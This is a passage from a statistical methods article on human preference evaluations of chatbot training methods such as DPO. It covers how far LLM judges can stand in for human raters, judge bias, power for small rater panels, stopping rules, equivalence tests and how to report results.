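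| Agreement with people | r² | Worth of 100 human judgments, unlimited judge labels | Worth with 900 judge-only items | Smallest detectable true win rate, unlimited judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| 65% | 0.09 | 110 | 109 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 119 | 117 | 63% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 133 | 129 | 62% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 196 | 179 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 278 | 236 | 58% |

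The last column assumes 80% power. At 75% agreement, a team that wants to detect a true win rate of 55% still needs about 590 human judgments, compared with 785 without a judge. A judge helps most when agreement is high, which usually means one answer is plainly better. It helps only modestly when preferences are noisy, as they tend to be when two methods start from the same model.

How much a model judge helps depends on both its agreement with humans and the weight λ given to its labels. In the balanced case with many judge labels, the best λ equals r, so it is 0.5 at 75% agreement. The simple version, which fixes λ at 1, gains nothing at 75% agreement. At 65%, it makes 100 human judgments only as informative as 71 would be without the judge.

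The DPO study's figures show what this would have meant in practice, assuming that people and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Unlimited GPT-4 judgments under the concise instruction would have made the 272 human judgments of DPO against PPO worth about 306. Under the simple instruction they would have been worth about 329, because agreement was slightly higher. The simple instruction gave the worse win rate when GPT-4 judged alone, but once people's choices have removed the bias, only the correlation matters. (The difference between 67% and 70% agreement is small enough to be noise.)

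These gains assume that the human judgments are independent. The judge can partly correct for an unlucky sample of prompts, but not for an unlucky sample of raters, so the number of raters still limits the effective sample size.

### Conditions for using a judge

Some teams measure agreement, find it high, and then run their tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that high agreement doesn't make it safe. With yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still give false positives about 37% of the time. With rating scales, the risk was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A judge with little random error can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one system, and the low noise makes that bias easier to mistake for a real difference.

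The corrected tests kept false positives near the intended 5%, as long as people labelled a random sample of the items. If people label only the items on which the judge seems unsure, the measured difference won't apply to the rest unless the analysis accounts for how the team chose the items. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels per system, and warns against tuning the judge's instructions on the same labels that later correct it. The judge would look more accurate on those labels than on other items, so the correction would be too small.

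A team also can't reuse a correction from an earlier comparison. With the concise instruction, GPT-4's win rates in the DPO study were 4 points too low for DPO, 5 for PPO at temperature 1 and 11 for SFT, even though the task, judge and opponent were the same. A team that corrected SFT's win rate by the bias measured on DPO would have removed little more than a third of the error.

### Savings reported in 2026

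The savings reported in recent papers fit this arithmetic, but they mostly depend on better judges than seem to be available for close chatbot comparisons. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when there are many more judge labels than human ones, the share of human labels saved equals r², so an r² of 0.4 saves 40% of them. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with the same r² multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5 on average, and a judge with an r² of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3.

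Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. For a balanced choice between two answers, those thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement with Arena votes implies an r² of about 0.13, below the lower threshold. GPT-5-nano's kappa of 0.45 with the two authors who rated HH answers implies an r² of about 0.20, roughly at that threshold.

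*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections at a realistic scale, using Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. It treats a random 10% of the votes as the human sample and uses GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For the pairing with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human sample is about 49 of 493 votes. If GPT-5.2 agrees with those voters 68% of the time, the variance formula implies that adding its judgments makes the estimate about as precise as one from 56 human votes alone. The 90% interval still extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate.

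A team can save more by choosing which items people label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses model judges to find the items on which human choices are hardest to predict, sends those items to people more often, and adjusts the analysis to account for this. On Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the 1,100 the best competing method needed.

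The 21% saving is relative to a competitor that also used a judge, not to human labels alone. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 385 human judgments and no model judge. The new method needs more because its intervals stay valid when a team checks the results continuously and stops whenever it likes. A team that fixes its sample size in advance doesn't need that protection.

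### When the judge shares the training data's tastes

A judge is especially hard to trust when it resembles the model that supplied the training preferences. Suppose a team trains a model with DPO on pairs labeled by GPT-4, then uses GPT-4 to judge the result. If GPT-4 chooses answers with numbered lists more often than people do, the trained model will produce more lists and GPT-4 will rate it higher for them. The win rate then partly measures how well the model has learned GPT-4's preferences.

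In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on human preferences and another on preferences from GPT-4-Turbo. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences scored 6.99 and the one trained on human preferences scored 6.72. They suspected that GPT-4 was biased towards the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, so they asked three in-house annotators to compare 160 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each. By majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences won 63 comparisons, the one trained on human preferences won 46, and 51 were ties.

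Devanathan and colleagues take this as support for the judge's result. The difference is in the same direction, but 63 wins against 46 gives a p-value between 0.10 and 0.13, which is too weak to confirm the advantage or rule out a bias in the judge's score. Their other results make the advantage look less certain. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the human-trained model scored higher on MT-Bench. When trained on half or a quarter of the data, the two DPO models scored almost the same.

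They also flipped half of the training labels at random, which leaves no information about which answer is better. The model trained on the scrambled GPT-4-Turbo labels scored 7.08, higher than the model trained on the original GPT-4-Turbo labels. It led the model trained on scrambled human labels by 0.38 points, compared with a gap of 0.27 points when both used the original labels. The original gap may therefore have little to do with who supplied the preferences.

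Defenders of model judges can reply that a single human rater is a poor standard too. People make mistakes, get bored and have odd tastes, so an average of several model judgments may match the consensus on an item better than one person's judgment does. Nakamura and colleagues also argue against treating human labels as the truth, because many disagreements between models and people come from ambiguous texts or unclear rules. In their study, making an unclear rule more specific increased agreement both among the human coders and between the coders and the models.

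When a model judge disagrees with one rater on a single item, the rater may be the one in the minority. But a win rate is an average of people's choices, including those of the minority, so a judge whose average differs from that of the relevant population is wrong about the win rate even if its reasons are good. Averaging more model judgments reduces random error but not any bias the models share. A small panel can reveal that bias by labeling items from the same comparison, although with 100 labels and 75% agreement between judge and panel, the measured bias has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

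## How should a team with few raters run and report a comparison?

A team with few raters should decide on its claim, sample size and analysis before anyone judges an answer, assign most prompts to just one rater each, and publish every judgment. These steps don't replace a larger panel, but they show the team early on which claims its panel can't support.

A team might have six raters and a budget of 600 judgments, or 100 per person. It has trained one DPO model and one SFT model from the same base model and wants to know whether people prefer the DPO model's replies in ordinary dialogue.

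### Choosing the claim

The team could claim that these six people prefer the DPO model, or that people like them do. Suppose the item correlation is 0.28, as in the DPO study, and the rater correlation is 0.025. With the assignment plan described below, the panel has 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 56% for the narrow claim and about 64% for the broad one. (The second figure would be 61% if the team didn't have to estimate the variation between raters from only six people.)

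The team also needs to decide on the smallest win rate that would matter. In medicine, patients can help set such a threshold. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better once their score changes by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Chatbot replies have no agreed equivalent, so the team has to consider how much work and money each method takes. DPO needs preference pairs, which SFT doesn't. If the team wouldn't bother to collect them for a win rate below 55%, its threshold is 55%.

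At a preference rate of 55%, the team can't expect to establish the broad claim, and even the narrow one has only about 59% power. The team should first try to recruit more people, because thirty raters with 20 judgments each would lower the detectable rate for the broad claim to about 57% without increasing the total number of judgments. If it can't recruit them, it should plan to make the narrow claim.

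Publishing the plan in advance lets readers check that the team didn't choose its claim after seeing the results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions for this purpose, including how the team selects outputs, what training raters get and how much statistical power the sample size gives.

### What a pilot can tell

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate how many the full study needs. In Lee's example, one model wins 28 of 50 comparisons, or 56%. Detecting a true win rate of 56% with 90% power would take about 731 judgments.

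A pilot with 28 wins in 50 judgments gives a very uncertain estimate of the win rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of 42% to 69%. If the true win rate is 69%, about 75 judgments are enough to detect the preference. If it is 50%, there is no preference to detect, and if it is 42%, raters prefer the other model. If raters had no preference, a pilot would be at least this lopsided, in either direction, 48% of the time.

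Lee also suggests that a team whose pilot shows a margin of 5 points or less should either consider switching to curated prompts or report the comparison as underpowered. But even when the true win rate is 60%, about one in five pilots with 50 judgments will show a margin that small. The team might then give up on a comparison it could have settled.

*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) shows how much the number of judgments a comparison needs can vary. Crowdworkers chose between sentences from two systems, with one worker per item, and the researchers calculated how many judgments it took on average to reach a decision. An easy comparison took 11 to 26 judgments, depending on the confidence level required. At the lowest confidence level, a harder one took 273 judgments when run on one day and 187 on another.

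A pilot is therefore a poor way to set the sample size, unless the result is extreme. The team should base the sample size on the smallest win rate that matters and use the pilot to find problems with the form. Fifty judgments are enough to show roughly how long each takes, whether raters call a third of the pairs ties, and whether they all understand "helpful" the same way.

A team should leave its pilot judgments out of the final result, since the form may change after the pilot. Including them would also bias the win rate upward if the team continues only after a promising pilot, though the bias can be small. For example, if two models are equally good and the team continues only after at least 28 wins in 50, adding those 50 judgments to 550 new ones raises the expected win rate by a little under one percentage point.

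### Open-ended or curated prompts?

Open-ended prompts are whatever users write, while curated prompts are a fixed set that researchers have chosen. Lee recommends open-ended prompts for claims about real use, and curated ones for ranking similar models on a small budget. The main evidence for curated prompts is that Lee measured less variance between prompts on MT-Bench (a median of 0.066) than on Chatbot Arena (0.102).

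Part of that gap comes from how Lee calculated it. Nearly every Arena prompt had one vote per pair of models, so the win rate on a single prompt could only be 0% or 100%. The calculation therefore treats differences between voters as differences between prompts and puts the variance within Arena prompts at zero. On MT-Bench, where prompts had several votes, the variance within prompts was 0.015. Adding the variance within prompts to the variance between prompts reduces the ratio from about 1.5 to about 1.3.

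Lower variance between prompts also doesn't help a team that collects one judgment per prompt, because its design effect for items is 1 either way. Curated prompts help such a team only if they widen the margin, for instance by leaving out greetings and other messages that any competent model answers the same way.

MT-Bench covers only structured tasks, so a win there is weak evidence about how well a model would help someone word an apology.

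*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) proposes ranking prompts by how informative the two models' answers are likely to be, and having people judge the top-ranked ones first. Suppose the two models give nearly identical answers to 60% of prompts, and DPO wins 60% of the time on the rest. If raters split evenly on the near-identical answers, DPO's overall win rate is 54%, which takes about 1,225 judgments to detect with 80% power. Detecting the 60% win rate on the other prompts takes only about 196. The team can still report an overall win rate if it says what share of prompts it left out and counts them as an even split. It should also have raters judge a few dozen of the omitted prompts to check that assumption.

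The team in the example wants to make a claim about ordinary dialogue, so it randomly samples 500 prompts from held-out conversations.

### Who judges what

All six raters judge the same 20 prompts, and each judges another 80 that nobody else sees. The table compares this plan with three alternatives, using the same correlations as before. The last column assumes that two raters agree on about 64% of prompts.

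| Plan for 600 judgments | Different prompts | Effective sample size | Margin of error for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared prompts | 600 | 173 | not measurable |
| 20 shared, 80 more per rater | 500 | 160 | ±10 points |
| 76 shared, 24 more per rater | 220 | 132 | ±5 points |
| All six judge the same 100 | 100 | 123 | ±4 points |

Giving all raters 20 prompts in common reduces precision only slightly and provides a rough measure of agreement. The team can also compare raters on the same material, although 20 prompts are too few to measure any one rater's taste well.

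*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used a similar plan with more overlap. All annotators rated the same set of about 35% of the items and split the rest. That study had only two or three annotators per language. With six raters, sharing 35% of the prompts would take about three quarters of the judgments.

Raters should have equal workloads. If the fastest rater did half of the 600 judgments and the others split the rest, the effective sample size without shared prompts would fall from 173 to 110. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* tested this on translations rated by pools of six and seven professionals. Equal workloads made the ranking of systems more repeatable for English–German, but very unequal workloads made it more repeatable for English–Chinese. The researchers still recommend equal workloads and attribute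 the English–Chinese result to noisy ratings of individual documents.

The same study found that rankings were much more repeatable when one rater scored every system's translation of a given document. A rater who chooses between two answers already judges both models. If the team adds a third model, the same rater should judge every pair of answers to a given prompt.

In studies that use scores, a shared set can also correct for leniency. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) subtracts 0.2 from an evaluator's other scores if their average on the shared set is 3.2 and the consensus is 3.0. The team shouldn't adjust choices between two models in this way. A rater who picks DPO unusually often has a taste that other people may share, and removing it would make the interval too narrow.

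Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, or which one the team hopes will win. Authors may recognise their own model's answers, so outside raters are better. If authors have to take part, the paper should say so and report their win rates separately. Mei and colleagues disclosed that authors served as coders in their audit, but checking whether a paper states its sample size is less open to wishful thinking than choosing between one's own model and a rival.

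### When to stop

A team that watches the results come in may be tempted to stop as soon as they look significant. This is called optional stopping, and *Big little lies* cites a survey in which 15.6% of researchers admitted to it. The running win rate fluctuates by chance, so every extra test raises the probability of a false positive.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the overall false-alarm rate rises when a team tests at equal intervals, and what threshold brings it back to 5%.

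| Number of tests | False alarms at p < 0.05 | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Pocock applied the correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if its organisers had planned five analyses. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the corrected threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

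If the team in the example tests after every 120 judgments, and the judgments are independent, DPO needs a win rate of about 61% at the first test and 55% at the last, compared with 54% for a single test at the end. The correction raises the final threshold only slightly, but the team has to fix the number of tests in advance.

A confidence sequence removes that restriction. It provides an interval after each judgment, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The team can then check the results whenever it likes and stop for any reason.

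One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets on each judgment at even odds. If people have no preference, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. Under one standard betting strategy, the gambler's money after w wins and l losses in n judgments is

$$E_n = \frac{2^n\, w!\, l!}{(n+1)!}$$

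The team can declare a preference as soon as the money reaches 20. To get the interval, the team can repeat the calculation with odds that are fair for each of the other possible win rates and keep the rates at which the money is still below 20. A team that can stop at any time needs a higher win rate to declare a preference. After 600 judgments, DPO needs about 57%, compared with 54% for a single planned test. Gao and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this betting method to combine human and model judgments.

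Stopping early doesn't save much when models are close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that such comparisons may need almost the whole planned test.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes another rule, stopping once the interval is narrow enough. Near 50%, the width depends almost entirely on the number of judgments, so this rule doesn't favour either model, but it is nearly the same as fixing the sample size. The paper also argues that Bayesian intervals remain valid under any stopping rule, because they depend only on the data and the starting assumption. That is correct in the Bayesian sense, but it doesn't limit how often a team announces a false winner. With a flat starting assumption, the Bayesian interval is almost identical to the ordinary one, so a team that stops as soon as the interval excludes 50% will announce false winners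 about as often as Pocock's table shows.

All these methods assume independent judgments, so none makes up for having only six raters. The simplest plan for this team is to collect all 600 judgments and then test once. Pocock also advised keeping interim results somewhat secret, which here means hiding the running score from the raters and whoever instructs them.

### Claiming that two methods are equally good

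An equivalence test can show that any difference between two methods is too small to matter, though no test can show that they are exactly equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The team first sets bounds on the win rate, say 45% and 55%, based on the smallest difference it cares about. It then tests whether the true win rate is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely inside the bounds.

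Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a lot of data. Even if they are exactly equal, a team with 600 independent judgments needs bounds of about 44% and 56% to have an 80% chance of showing it. Narrowing the bounds to 47% and 53% takes about 2,400 judgments. For the broad claim, with only six raters and a rater correlation of 0.025, the bounds have to be about 37% and 63%. A team that used those bounds could call two methods equally good when people prefer one of them 60% of the time.

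Whether two models count as equivalent also depends on the bounds. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small preference-trained model and GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale, with equivalence bounds of ±0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models counted as equivalent, but they wouldn't have with bounds of ±0.2. Readers can trust such a result more if the team published its bounds before it collected the data.

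Ties are evidence of equivalence, so the test should include them. *TextSeal* (2026) did this when it tested whether readers judged a model's text to be worse when it carried a hidden watermark. Suppose DPO has 60 wins, 486 ties and 54 losses. If each tie counts as half a win, the simple 90% interval for its win rate runs from 49% to 52%, which is good evidence that the models are close. Without the ties, the interval runs from about 45% to 60%.

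### Writing up the result

Suppose the team has finished. A results paragraph could read as follows, with invented data:

> Six raters compared one DPO checkpoint with one SFT checkpoint on a random sample of 500 held-out dialogue prompts. All six are graduate students in education and fluent in English. None is an author or knew which methods we were comparing, and each earned £15 an hour. All six judged the same 20 prompts, and one rater judged each of the other 480. They answered the question "Which reply is more helpful?" and could call a tie. DPO had 300 wins, 96 ties and 204 losses, a win rate of 58% counting each tie as half a win. The individual raters' win rates for DPO were 71%, 64%, 60%, 54%, 53% and 46%. The 95% interval for the overall win rate is 54% to 62% for these raters and 48% to 68% for people like them. We planned for 80% power to detect a true win rate of 56% for these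 raters and 64% for people like them. On the shared prompts, pairs of raters agreed 58% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.31). We fixed the sample size in advance and tested once. The supplement contains the rating form, the prompts, both sets of answers and all 600 judgments with anonymous rater codes.

The wider interval treats each of the six raters' win rates as one data point. The win rates have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and the multiplier for six raters is 2.57, which gives an interval of 49% to 67%. Allowing for chance variation in which 20 prompts the raters shared widens it slightly, to 48–68%.

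The team can say that its panel preferred DPO, but it should report the broad comparison as underpowered. One rater preferred the SFT model, and without the rater who liked DPO most, the overall win rate would fall from 58% to 55%. Many papers would report only the 58% and a p-value well below 0.001, from a test that treats the 504 decisive judgments as independent. That would be misleading because it ignores the differences between raters.

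A reader would need more than the paragraph to repeat the study. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form for the full details of a single experiment, most of which a team can fill in before it starts. Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. Mei and colleagues give a shorter list of 20 details and expect about 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The list includes the instructions to raters, the reason for choosing the criterion and any ethics review, which the team could put in an appendix.

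Mei and colleagues also wrote an example paragraph based on their own audit. In it, they report that their coders agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but in their methods section they report 81% and 0.51. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and readers can resolve them only with the underlying data, which the team released.

Raw judgments also allow analyses that the original team didn't think of, if each row identifies the rater and the item. Pandita and colleagues needed such data, not just a table of averages, to find that the best number of ratings per item for one measure of model error rose from 40 to 100 when they tracked individual raters.
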